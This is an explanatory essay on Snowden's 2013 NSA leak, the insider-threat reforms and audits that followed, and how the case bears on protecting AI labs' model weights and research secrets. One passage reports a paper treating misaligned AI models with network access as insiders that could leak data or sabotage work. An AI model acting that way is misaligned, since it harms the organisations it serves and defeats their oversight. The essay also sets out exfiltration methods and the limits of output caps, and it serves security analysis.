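# The 2013 Snowden disclosures as an insider-threat and whistleblowing precedent for AI labs

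## What Edward Snowden took from the NSA, and what came of it

In June 2013, newspapers in Britain and the United States began publishing secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Their source was Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old computer specialist who worked for the agency through private contractors. The documents described surveillance little known to the public, including a programme that collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. US prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, the main American law against disclosing defence secrets, and he has lived in Russia ever since. Congress ended the bulk phone programme in 2015, and two federal appeals courts ruled it unlawful.

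AI laboratories, like the NSA, keep their most valuable secrets on networks run by trusted staff. Security specialists call the resulting problem *insider threat*, the risk that someone with authorised access uses it to harm the organisation, whatever the motive. The risk is greatest with a *privileged user*, such as a system administrator, whose account can reach or change far more than an ordinary user's. Laboratory employees may also face Snowden's decision about whom to tell if they come to believe that their employer is doing something dangerous. *Exfiltration* means moving data out of the systems where it is meant to stay. To *leak* is to give confidential information to someone not authorised to have it, often a journalist. A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports what they believe to be wrongdoing or serious danger to someone who can act on it.

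### How the documents left

The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), released with heavy redactions after a two-year inquiry. It is harshly critical of Snowden, and its basic weakness is that committee staff did not interview him or any likely witness, to avoid interfering with a future trial. For his co-workers' recollections, they relied on officials who had read reports of interviews conducted by others. The review is still the best source for dates and for the jobs he held.

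According to the committee, Snowden worked at the CIA from 2006, first for a contractor and then as an employee in technical support. He left in 2009 for a firm that Dell bought that year. In March 2012 Dell moved him to the NSA's site in Hawaii as a system administrator, where his job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers. A year later he joined another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst of foreign computer networks, which gave him access to more documents. His vetting had gaps. The NSA checked the shared clearance database before the CIA had updated his record, and the investigators who renewed his clearance in 2011 never spoke to his CIA supervisors. Their only character references were his mother and his girlfriend. It is unclear whether a better check would have kept him out, and the committee concedes this about the database check.

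None of his methods needed advanced skill. The committee found that he began copying internal web pages in bulk on 12 July 2012, using automated download tools that the NSA kept on its networks for administrators' ordinary work. Later he used his administrator's rights to search colleagues' personal network drives. He gathered the files on his own network drive and took them out on removable media. Packet Storm's *NSA had NFI about opsec* dates the exfiltration from August 2012 to May 2013, which is consistent with his copying the files first and removing them later.

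Snowden's coworkers and the NSA's systems had chances to detect the theft, but for most of those ten months it looked like his normal work. A fellow administrator saw that Snowden's drive held far more than most and asked him why. He said he was downloading software patches, which was plausible. The copying set off no alert because his job involved moving large amounts of data. After he changed employers, he drove twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours, though he no longer had any work in that building.

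It is disputed whether he also used other people's logins. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) accuses him of obtaining colleagues' credentials "through misleading means", and the full report adds that one of those colleagues lost a security clearance and resigned. An earlier Reuters story, citing an unnamed source, said 20 to 25 colleagues may have given him their passwords. ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014) reported that Snowden denied stealing passwords or tricking anyone out of them. The committee's evidence is an NSA briefing from July 2013, which no court has tested. His administrator's rights alone explain much of his access.

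His motive is just as contested, partly because of when he began downloading. Snowden has said his "breaking point" came in March 2013, when James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, falsely told Congress that the NSA did not collect data on Americans. The committee pointed out that the downloads began eight months earlier, only weeks after a manager reprimanded Snowden over an email quarrel about a faulty patch. Snowden replied that the early downloading was for HEARTBEAT, a work project that management had authorised, according to The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden In New Report* (2016). In his 2019 memoir he writes that he had gone looking for evidence of mass surveillance, to confirm suspicions dating from 2009, and that he read documents before he copied any. He could have had a grudge, a legitimate reason to handle the files, and a sincere worry about their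 contents all at once.

Snowden first wrote to the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and to the filmmaker Laura Poitras in January 2013. In May he told his supervisor that he needed medical leave, and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen reported him to NSA security on 5 June, the day the first story appeared.

### How many documents

The number of files Snowden copied, the number he handed over and the number published differ by orders of magnitude, but accounts of the case often confuse them.

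The government estimates that Snowden copied about 1.5 million files from an internal NSA network and a top-secret network that several agencies share, according to *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), the House Intelligence Committee's announcement of its report. Officials had earlier put the number at 1.7 million. Snowden told Vanity Fair that this larger number was "simply a scare number" that covered everything he had ever digitally interacted with in his career, as quoted in Techdirt's *Snowden Says NSA Is Lying When It Claims He Didn't Raise Concerns* (2014). He says he took far fewer. He also says he tried to leave a trail so that investigators could tell the files he took from those he only opened, but that the NSA missed it, according to a Wired interview excerpted in Truthdig's *Edward Snowden*.

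Statements by two senior intelligence officials support his objection. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA at the time, later said, "I don't think anybody really knows what he actually took with him." Alexander explained that the agency could count the documents Snowden had touched and might have downloaded, which came to more than a million. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that officials assumed Snowden took whatever he touched. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Lie About Edward Snowden Just Won't Die* (2014) collects both statements. The foundation is an advocacy group on Snowden's side, but the words are the officials' own. So 1.5 million is best read as an upper limit on the number of documents he may have taken.

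He gave journalists far fewer documents, though nobody has published a complete count. Alan Rusbridger, then editor of the Guardian, told a British parliamentary inquiry that his paper had received about 58,000 files, according to Mic's *99% Of Edward Snowden's Secret Files Still Haven't Been Published*. Barton Gellman, who covered the story for the Washington Post, has described an archive of more than 50,000 documents that Snowden sent to him and Poitras. These sets may overlap, and only Greenwald and Poitras held everything. In November 2013, Alexander estimated that Snowden had given journalists between 50,000 and 200,000 documents.

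Few of these documents have been published. By August 2016 the press had printed or referred to less than 0.1% of the 1.5 million, or fewer than 1,500 documents, according to the committee. That agrees with later tallies of a little over 1,200 published in whole or part by 2019, excluding about 2,100 issues of an internal NSA newsletter. Those 1,200 would be about 2% of the Guardian's 58,000 files. Ewen MacAskill, a Guardian reporter who met Snowden in Hong Kong, puts the published share at about 1% in Computer Weekly's *Why only 1% of the Snowden Archive will ever be published*. He says this is mainly because readers lost interest. Much of the material was also technical jargon, and some of it concerned operations that Snowden had asked the reporters to leave alone.

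### What they showed, and what the courts and Congress did

The first document to appear was a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA records of its customers' calls every day. The records were metadata, which showed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which let it demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. NSA analysts started from a suspect's number and looked at the numbers it had been in touch with, then at those numbers' contacts. In 2012 they started from 288 numbers and looked at about 6,000, out of a database that covered a large part of the country. A federal oversight board later found no case in which the programme had directly led to the discovery of an unknown terrorist plot, though it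 said the records had supplied some extra leads. Other documents described PRISM, under which companies such as Google and Facebook had to hand over the communications of particular foreign targets. Early reports that the NSA had direct access to the companies' servers were wrong. Still other documents showed that the agency tapped the private links between the companies' data centres abroad.

The phone programme did not last long after it was exposed. Civil liberties groups had struggled to challenge NSA surveillance in court because they could not prove that it affected them, and the Verizon order gave them that proof. In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, the federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The government had argued in effect that every phone record was relevant because any of them might later prove useful. The judges found that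 this made the word "relevant" meaningless, but they did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. A month later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the phone companies. The government then needed a court's approval to obtain records, and each request had to be tied to a specific person, account or number.

In September 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went a little further in *United States v. Moalin*. The defendants were four Somali immigrants convicted of sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab, and officials had publicly cited their case as a success for the phone programme. The court ruled that the collection had broken the surveillance statute and may well have been unconstitutional. It also found that the officials' public claims about the programme's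 role did not match the classified record. It upheld the convictions because the phone records had not tainted the trial evidence.

### Charges and exile

None of this changed Snowden's legal position. In June 2013 federal prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act, one for passing on national defence information and one for passing on classified communications intelligence. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. The Act does not allow a defendant to argue that the disclosure served the public interest. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden has said he would come home for a fair trial in which he could make that argument.

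Snowden flew from Hong Kong to Moscow on 23 June 2013. The committee wrote that he fled to Russia; his defenders say that he was on his way to Ecuador and that the US government stranded him by revoking his passport. Russia granted him asylum that August and citizenship in 2022, and he has never stood trial. In October 2026 his Russian lawyer said that Snowden's wife and children were also applying for citizenship through the ordinary procedure, according to Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026).

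### How much harm

In 2016 the House committee concluded, with the endorsement of its members from both parties, that Snowden had caused "tremendous damage". It wrote in its summary that the government had lost sources of intelligence that had saved American lives, and that repairs had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars and would eventually cost billions. It added that most of the documents he removed concerned military and intelligence matters, not anyone's privacy. By June 2016 a Defense Department review had identified 13 high-risk issues.

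Redactions hide nearly all the detail behind these findings, so outsiders can check little of it. The visible text does show that part of the damage estimate rests on assumption. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents to estimate the *maximum* possible damage, and the committee said American troops would face greater risk *if* Russia or China had the files. It also admitted that nobody knew which documents a foreign government held. The intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset, mostly documents that had appeared in the press. Because it is uncertain how many files Snowden took, it is also uncertain how much harm he did.

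The committee wrote that Snowden "has had, and continues to have" contact with Russian intelligence services, which he denies. The only unredacted evidence it offered that he gave Russia secrets was a remark by a Russian member of parliament, which, according to The Intercept, began with "I think". Chris Inglis, the NSA's deputy director at the time of the leak, said he did not believe Snowden had been working for the Russians or the Chinese.

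Gellman gave the sharpest reply to the summary in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He acknowledged that he was not neutral, since he had received the files and published stories from them. Of the committee's six examples of Snowden's dishonesty, he called four plainly false. One was that Snowden had never earned a high-school equivalency diploma; Gellman had seen the state's test records and gave the diploma's number. The full report, released three months later, acknowledged in a footnote that an associate of Snowden's claimed to have seen such records. Such errors are a reason not to take the redacted parts on trust, though they do not show that the committee was wrong about the harm.

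Gellman thought that the leak had done much more good than damage, though he did not claim it was harmless, and he asked what ought to count as damage. After he and a colleague reported that the NSA was tapping the links between data centres, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo decided to encrypt them. The agency lost a source of intelligence and had to go to the companies with a legal demand instead. No amount of declassified evidence would settle whether that change was a loss, as an intelligence officer might see it, or a reform, as a privacy lawyer might.

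### An insider breach and an act of whistleblowing

The committee also concluded that Snowden "was not a whistleblower", using the word in its legal sense. American law protects people who take classified evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector general, Congress or another authorised recipient, but Snowden took his to the press. Whether the authorised routes would have served him is disputed. His supporters call him a whistleblower in the everyday sense, as Richman (2026) does in *Privacy's Defenders Podcast* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

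In the everyday sense of the word, Snowden was a whistleblower for at least part of what he did. He believed that the phone programme was wrong, he gave the evidence to people who could act on it, and two appeals courts later agreed that the programme was unlawful. He was also an insider threat by any definition a security officer would use, because he used his privileged access against his employer and took a great many secrets. He can be both because being an insider threat depends on a person's access and the harm they might do with it, while being a whistleblower depends on what they believed and whom they told.

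The case is hard because Snowden removed so much more than he needed to expose the phone programme. The committee complained that most of the files he *removed* had nothing to do with privacy. His lawyer, Ben Wizner, called it bad faith to say that the documents he *disclosed* were not mostly about surveillance. Both descriptions can be accurate, because most of the sorting happened after Snowden had taken the files in bulk. He told the reporters to keep to mass surveillance, and relied on their judgement and their ability to keep the rest safe.

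## What the NSA changed to stop another insider, and what audits found

The US government had begun writing rules against insider threats before Snowden copied anything. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked material. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which told agencies with classified networks to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. Common standards followed in November 2012. Each agency had to put a senior official in charge, train its staff, monitor what people did on classified networks, and bring together its security, personnel and computer records so that someone could notice a pattern across them.

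These standards came too late to stop Snowden, and they might not have stopped him anyway. He had been copying files for four months when they came out. Agencies then had 180 days to set up a programme, a deadline that fell in the month he flew to Hong Kong. Reuters reported in October 2013 that the NSA had not installed its newest monitoring software at the Hawaii site because the network there lacked the capacity to run it. Even with the software, the standards relied on detecting unusual behaviour, and Snowden's copying looked like his normal work. The standards also did not require anyone to approve copying files onto removable media.

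### The controls announced after June 2013

The NSA's response, called Secure the Net, eventually consisted of 40 initiatives to tighten controls on computer systems and data and to monitor staff more closely. The agency's director wanted them all finished by June 2015. Some would have hindered Snowden much more than others.

The NSA's most direct change was to limit removable media, since that was how the files left the building. Only approved staff, called data transfer agents, may use it to move data on or off a system. Having fewer agents means fewer people can carry files out, but an administrator whose job is moving files is the sort of person an agency would approve.

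*Two-person control* is a rule that a second authorised person must approve a sensitive action or be present for it. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, spoke of requiring two people to be present before anyone could reach certain data, according to Freethought Blogs' *NSA cutting number of system administrators* (2013). If the NSA had applied such a rule to copying onto removable media, Snowden would have had to deceive or recruit a colleague each time he copied files that way. The two-person initiative that auditors later examined was narrower, covering data centres and machine rooms. It would probably have done little to stop Snowden, who by the House committee's account took the files over the network.

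Two-stage authentication makes an administrator prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a physical card. It would have made colleagues' passwords much less useful to Snowden, if he used any, but his own account would have worked as before. Monitoring privileged users could have raised the earliest alarm, when he began the automated downloads, but only if it could distinguish those downloads from ordinary administration.

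The NSA also planned to sort its administrators into tiers and give each tier only the access its tasks required, which security specialists call *least privilege*. Narrower access might have kept Snowden out of his colleagues' network drives. Having fewer administrators makes theft less likely but doesn't limit what each of them can take.

That last measure got the most attention. In August 2013 Alexander told a conference in New York that the agency was cutting its system administrators, then about 1,000 people, "by about 90 percent", though "not fast enough", according to a Reuters story in The Fiscal Times. In a passage quoted by Hurt (2013), the agency said the plan was older than the leaks, which had only sped it up. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would take several years, as a new cloud system automated work that people did by hand. It is unclear whether the NSA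 ever got near 90%. The best official evidence covers all privileged users, not just administrators, and shows that their number increased.

### The 2016 audit

That evidence comes from *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), an audit by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. The office is an independent watchdog inside the NSA's parent department. Congress ordered the audit in a classified annex to an intelligence law, and a heavily redacted version became public in June 2017 after a freedom of information request.

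The auditors worked from January to July 2016 and visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, its Utah data centre and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They examined seven of the 40 initiatives, all concerning privileged access, because they thought these carried the most risk. They did not choose the sites or initiatives at random, so their results are weak evidence about the other 33.

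In June 2015 the NSA told the House and Senate intelligence committees that 34 of the 40 initiatives were complete. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined seven initiatives and concluded that the agency had carried out two effectively and two partly, and had not carried out the other three effectively.

The NSA had succeeded with the two easier measures. It had designed the tiered system for administrators and written a policy for it. It had also counted its administrators and removed privileged access from users who did not need it.

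Two-person control was only partly in place. Staff followed a consistent process for authorising entry to the machine rooms, but the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, and the NSA had no guidance on managing the keys. It also did not monitor people closely enough once they were inside. Two-stage authentication did not yet cover all of the highest-risk administrators, and officials said they had no formal process for deciding which of them to include first.

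One of the three failures was that the NSA monitored only some privileged users. The other two were failures to reduce numbers, and the agency could not say what the starting numbers had been.

Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. It gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a figure in June 2013, but officials told auditors that the figure came from a manually kept spreadsheet they no longer had. That summer the agency removed privileged access from a group of users and made them apply by email to get it back. It recorded the reduction as complete in July, though the applications continued until September. The number of privileged users then rose steadily until at least May 2016. The auditors objected that the NSA had reported the purge as the reduction, when it should have used the number of users left afterward as the baseline for one.

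Much the same happened with data transfer agents. The handwritten or hand-typed list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so officials estimated how many there were. In January 2014 the NSA made everyone reapply. It received fewer requests than its estimate and counted the difference as a reduction, but the number of approved agents grew over the following year. The deputy chief information officer said the real purpose had been to identify and vet every agent, not to have fewer of them. That was worth doing, because an agency is safer when it knows who can carry files out, but the initiative had promised a reduction.

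*NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler's suggestion that someone might have made the lists unusable on purpose, either to spare the agency embarrassment or to help a spy. The released text of the audit contains no evidence of this, and poor record-keeping is enough to explain why the lists were unusable.

The auditors blamed the failures on the lack of a plan. Working groups decided what would count as completing each initiative, but nobody wrote down their discussions, and staff sometimes prepared the internal report on an initiative after declaring it complete. The NSA assessed the risks to its own systems only in April 2016, almost three years after the leak. The auditors concluded that the NSA's work "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats".

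### The NSA's reply

Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, agreed with all of the audit's recommendations. Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* reported that these included better management of the keys to server racks, and two-stage authentication and automated monitoring for all administrators. But he thought the audit was too harsh, and called the agency's progress "a good news story". He argued that the NSA had reacted quickly because the risk was urgent, and that it could not have finished everything by June 2015. He added that no organisation can eliminate insider threats, and that official policy had shifted from "need to know" towards "need to share".

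The auditors accepted that the NSA had been working in a crisis, but they kept their criticism and asked for fuller answers on three recommendations. When the audit became public, the agency told FCW's *Watchdog* that it ran "one of the most complicated IT environments in the world" and had never stopped improving its security.

Urgency is a good excuse for how the NSA acted in the summer of 2013, but a weaker one for June 2015, when it told Congress that most of the work was done. According to the released text, the agency was more concerned with taking some action on each initiative than with checking whether the action had reduced the risk, and it counted partly completed initiatives as complete, though the text contains no accusation of lying.

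The total cost of these changes is unclear. The released text of the audit gives no budget for Secure the Net, and the House committee's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars was for repairing the damage from the leak. The changes also made work less convenient, because each restriction took away access that somebody had been using. The number of privileged users may have risen again because people needed the access, or because approvers granted it too easily. The auditors did find that approvers lacked a consistent process.

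### Later audits

In July 2018 the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2018), the agency's own watchdog, published the first unclassified version of its regular report to Congress, covering October 2017 to March 2018. *NSA Watchdog* (Ackerman, 2018) reported the main findings on computer security. Inspectors found "many instances of non-compliance" with the rules. System security plans were often inaccurate or incomplete, data centres and equipment rooms still lacked proper two-person control, and staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses. The scanning failure matters less for a case like Snowden's, because a virus scan does not stop anyone from taking files out.

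ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019) reported the same findings again for the six months to March 2019. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021 still listed them as significant outstanding problems, and the report for the same months of 2022 did so in nearly the same words. The public versions give no figures, so it is unclear how many sites had these problems or whether the number was falling. The total number of open recommendations, on all subjects, did fall from 764 to 561 between those two reports.

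A separate audit also examined removable media, focusing on the more serious risk of data getting out. The NSA said it had put controls in place and was improving them. The NSA Office of the Inspector General was due to review those improvements by December 2021, but later moved the date to September 2022. At the end of that month, nine years after Snowden left with his files, the office was still testing them.

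Congress ordered another audit of the NSA's defences against insiders, which the inspector general completed in 2021. It covered the agency's security and counterintelligence staff, who ran or supported 27 activities against insider threats. The auditors reviewed some of these activities and found increased risks, including in how the NSA controlled classified material being brought in or removed. They made 15 recommendations, but the details are secret.

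### Later insiders

Later prosecutions are a lopsided test of the reforms, because anyone the controls deterred never became a case. Harold Martin, a contractor, began taking secret documents home in the late 1990s, so nothing the NSA did in 2013 could have prevented most of his thefts. But he worked at the agency until 2015, through the first two years of Secure the Net, and the FBI did not arrest him until August 2016. According to Politico, the tip that led to him came from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company that had received strange messages from his Twitter account. He pleaded guilty in 2019 and received nine years in prison. Nghia Pho, an NSA software developer, took classified material home from 2010 until March 2015. Both men were already removing secrets when the NSA introduced the new controls, which apparently failed to catch either of them in the many months that followed.

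After the reforms, the NSA could trace a leak quickly, at least a careless one, but it did not prevent Reality Winner's. In May 2017, about three months after she started as a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia, Winner printed a single report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems, carried it out and mailed it to The Intercept. Limits on removable media could not stop her from taking paper, but print records helped identify her. They showed that six people had printed the report, and of those only Winner had been in email contact with The Intercept from her work computer. The FBI arrested her within about a month of the leak, and she received 63 months in prison.

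Other agencies had not learned from Snowden's leak either. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer with administrator's rights, copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began publishing the next year. A CIA task force found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable media. The CIA did not know about the loss until WikiLeaks announced it. Schulte's theft is the closest of these cases to Snowden's, and it came three years after the NSA began fixing the same weaknesses.

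In 2022, Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began sharing secrets on Discord, an online chat service. At first he typed them out, and later he photographed printed documents. He did not work at the NSA, so his case tests the government-wide rules of 2011 and 2012 rather than Secure the Net. The Air Force's inspector general found that his unit had no controls on printing and that he often worked night shifts with little supervision. His supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and warned him more than once. Some colleagues who knew more withheld the details from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction.

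## Insider threat: how far the case carries over to model weights

The NSA was protecting documents, while an AI lab's most closely guarded asset is usually its *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's limits, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

Snowden's case is a better precedent for the theft of a lab's research secrets than for the theft of its weights, although weights get most of the attention. One administrator took an enormous archive from the NSA, an agency that specialises in secrets. AI labs have administrators too, so the argument is that they should expect the same and adopt the controls that would have stopped him. This assumes that one insider can take everything, that labs are exposed as the NSA was, and that the controls work and are practical for labs. Weights fit these assumptions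 less well than research secrets do.

### How AI security writers use Snowden

The best-known study of the problem, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), does not make this argument. Published by RAND, an American research institute, it draws on interviews with about 30 experts to describe 38 ways to steal weights and propose defences against them. It names Snowden once, in a discussion of backdoors, which are flaws planted in security products on purpose. It cites his disclosures as evidence that the NSA had tried to plant them, with mixed success. For the scale of state hacking, it cites a Washington Post story based on the leaked files, which reported that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. It does not discuss how Snowden got the documents out.

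RAND's examples of recruited insiders are spies, including Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst who worked for Cuba, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also do not mention Snowden in the main chapters of *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's later study of how to protect research secrets.

Some writers on AI do count Snowden as an insider case. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, list him in a footnote with five other Americans, including Montes, Hanssen and Chelsea Manning, but the insiders they are concerned with are AI models. They argue that a model with access to classified networks could leak or sabotage much as an employee could, and that government programmes for watching insiders should cover models too. Only Snowden's authorised access matters to that argument.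 Anyone arguing from his theft to the theft of weights has to combine the facts of his case with RAND's proposals.

### What RAND proposed

RAND grades protection on five *security levels*, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the top operations of the most capable states. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders and criminal syndicates. A lab at SL2 has guarded data centres, encrypted weights and logs of who used the weights, but RAND still considers insiders one of the lab's biggest risks.

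SL3's main idea is to let very few people access the weights directly. At most 100 people could run their own code on them, through an interface that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights freely, on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. At most 20 could make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy.

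Two people would also have to approve any change to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the rule. Otherwise, a programmer acting alone could rewrite the interface to remove its limits.

SL3 also includes an insider-threat programme. The lab would check the background of every employee, and every six months it would screen those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It would train staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Outside testers, given an employee's login, would try to steal the weights.

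The limit on output would have made the most difference in Hawaii. Snowden's copying passed for ordinary work, but the limit applies whether or not the copying looks suspicious.

### How long copying would take

RAND gives 400 KB an hour as an example of such a cap, and puts some of the leading models of 2024 at 1 TB or more. At that rate, copying a 1 TB model without a break would take 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years. A 20 KB memo, roughly 3,000 words of plain text, would take three minutes.

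The 285-year figure overstates the strength of the defence, by RAND's own account. A thief could copy a compressed version that keeps only 4 bits of each weight, a quarter of the data if the original uses 16, and still get decent performance. Many models also consist of partly separate components called experts, so even a portion of the weights, such as 25%, might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises labs to assume the weights are at least ten times smaller than their full size.

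It also describes a looser option, which lets each approved researcher take out 1 GB a month and gives perhaps 50 accounts this quota. The times below are calculated from these numbers.

| What the thief copies | At 400 KB an hour | One monthly quota | 50 monthly quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model (1 TB) | 285 years | 83 years | 20 months |
| 4-bit version (250 GB) | 71 years | 21 years | 5 months |
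| A quarter of the 4-bit version (62.5 GB) | 18 years | 5 years | about 5 weeks |
| Memo (20 KB) | 3 minutes | at once | at once |

The 50 quotas are a weak point in the proposal. Together they allow 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model, although RAND suggests in the same passage keeping total output below about 1% a year. One person, especially an administrator, might get control of many accounts, even though fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire. RAND's automated monitoring for unusual jumps in traffic might catch this, but a lab that used quotas would still be wise to cap the total.

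### Can one insider take everything?

For weights, this depends almost entirely on whether the lab has limits like these. Without them, the theft could be much easier than Snowden's. His files were scattered across a network, whereas a model's weights are stored in one place, and a fingernail-sized memory card can hold 1 TB.

With the limits in place, an ordinary researcher could not steal the model fast enough for it to be useful. Most of the danger then comes from the few dozen people who can copy the weights or work with them in the isolated room. The room's security depends on the search at the door, and RAND concedes that it may become harder to be sure nobody is carrying a digital device.

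Research secrets are much harder to contain than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them *algorithmic insights*, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on them. Some of the most valuable are also the simplest, so they lack what the study calls a natural "size defense". Experts at the study's workshop said that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A cap of 400 KB an hour would not stop someone who can remember the idea, and the study concludes that a single knowledgeable employee can be enough for a theft.

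Stolen weights are useful to more people than a stolen idea. Anyone with enough computing power to run the weights can use them immediately, while using an idea takes data, engineers and enough computing power to train a model. But a rival that has all of these can apply the idea to every model it builds afterwards, so some ideas may be worth more than any one set of weights.

The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access to only some of the secrets. But a lab that divided up its research this way would still be vulnerable to a thief in Snowden's position if its administrators could read all of it.

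### Are labs exposed in the same way?

The known insider cases at AI companies mostly concern knowledge. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to his own cloud account in 2022 and 2023. According to the indictment, he avoided detection partly by pasting the material into a notes application on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs. He was also involved with technology companies in China at the time. Google discovered these uploads only at the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after he began. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Like Snowden, he used legitimate access and everyday software and worked slowly enough to go unnoticed, though his motive was very different.

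A case at OpenAI may not have involved files. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI arrested an engineer there in October 2026 over a hidden recording device. OpenAI had found the device on 30 September behind a television in an executive conference room, which the complaint says he had no authority to enter. A second device allegedly turned up five days later in an unattended bag. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or attempting to intercept speech, which carries up to five years in prison. No plea had been reported by 14 October, and he is presumed innocent.

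Counterintelligence officials assisted with the case, but prosecutors have not alleged a motive or direction by a foreign government. OpenAI says nobody took weights, source code or customer data. The device's contents were encrypted, and nothing made public by mid-October showed what it had recorded. If the allegations are true, limits on access to the weights would not have helped, because the device was meant to record conversations.

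Model weights have leaked too. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's model appeared online in 2023 after the company gave it to approved researchers that year, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked Mistral's model in early 2024. These people had authorised access, so they fit the definition of an insider threat, but monitoring the developers' own staff would not have stopped them.

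This short list includes only what came to light, so it would leave out a competent spy who copied a model's weights.

The two kinds of theft also differ in motive. Snowden wanted to publish evidence, and weights make poor evidence. An employee who believed a lab was hiding a danger would want test results, emails or memos, all of which are small files. Someone who wants the weights is more likely to be a spy or to have a buyer, which may be why Hanssen is a better example for RAND's purposes than Snowden. The exception would be an employee who thinks everyone should have the model.

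Labs also have some problems that the NSA did not have in 2013, including AI itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase might show employees material they aren't authorized to see. Snowden had to set up automated tools to collect files, but a lab employee might only have to ask the assistant for them.

Hiring poses another risk. Snowden worked under his own name, but Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic told investors it has been, and expects to remain, a target of people applying for jobs under false identities. The company also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

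### When a spy poses as an ally

A foreign agent can often get an employee's help through deception, without bribes or threats that the employee might refuse and report. RAND points out that the agent can lie about who they are and what they want, and can fit the story to the employee's beliefs. The agent can claim to want openness if the employee thinks the lab should be more open, or offer a plan that will supposedly slow AI down if the employee thinks it is advancing too fast.

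RAND notes that Cuba recruited Montes through her opposition to US policy in Central America. Unlike an employee deceived in this way, she knew whom she was working for.

The experts RAND consulted thought recruitment of this general kind, by payment or persuasion, was likely to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. They put the chance of success at 60–80% for the group of attackers that includes crime syndicates, and above 80% for a top-priority operation by a leading state. These are rough judgements, and the experts' views on human spying varied widely.

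An employee contacted by a stranger claiming to be a reporter or a safety campaigner could hand documents to a hostile state while believing they were protecting the public. Snowden's case can make this danger look smaller than it is, because he was in a much stronger position. He approached the journalists himself, and they had public records he could check.

Criticism of a lab is a poor guide to which employees to watch, because an agent trying to recruit an employee can exploit almost any sincere belief, as well as vanity or debt. A better defence is to give worried employees someone to talk to whose identity they can verify. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reporting channels and whistleblower protection in the second of their five security levels, alongside ordinary precautions such as disk encryption.

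### Do the controls work at a bearable cost?

RAND's levels rest on expert judgement rather than trials, and the experts disagreed about some of the measures that matter most against insiders. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They were just as divided over limits on output, which some considered extremely useful and nearly painless and others considered ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Even measures that everyone supports may not be carried out fully, as at the NSA, where auditors found unlocked server racks three years after the leak.

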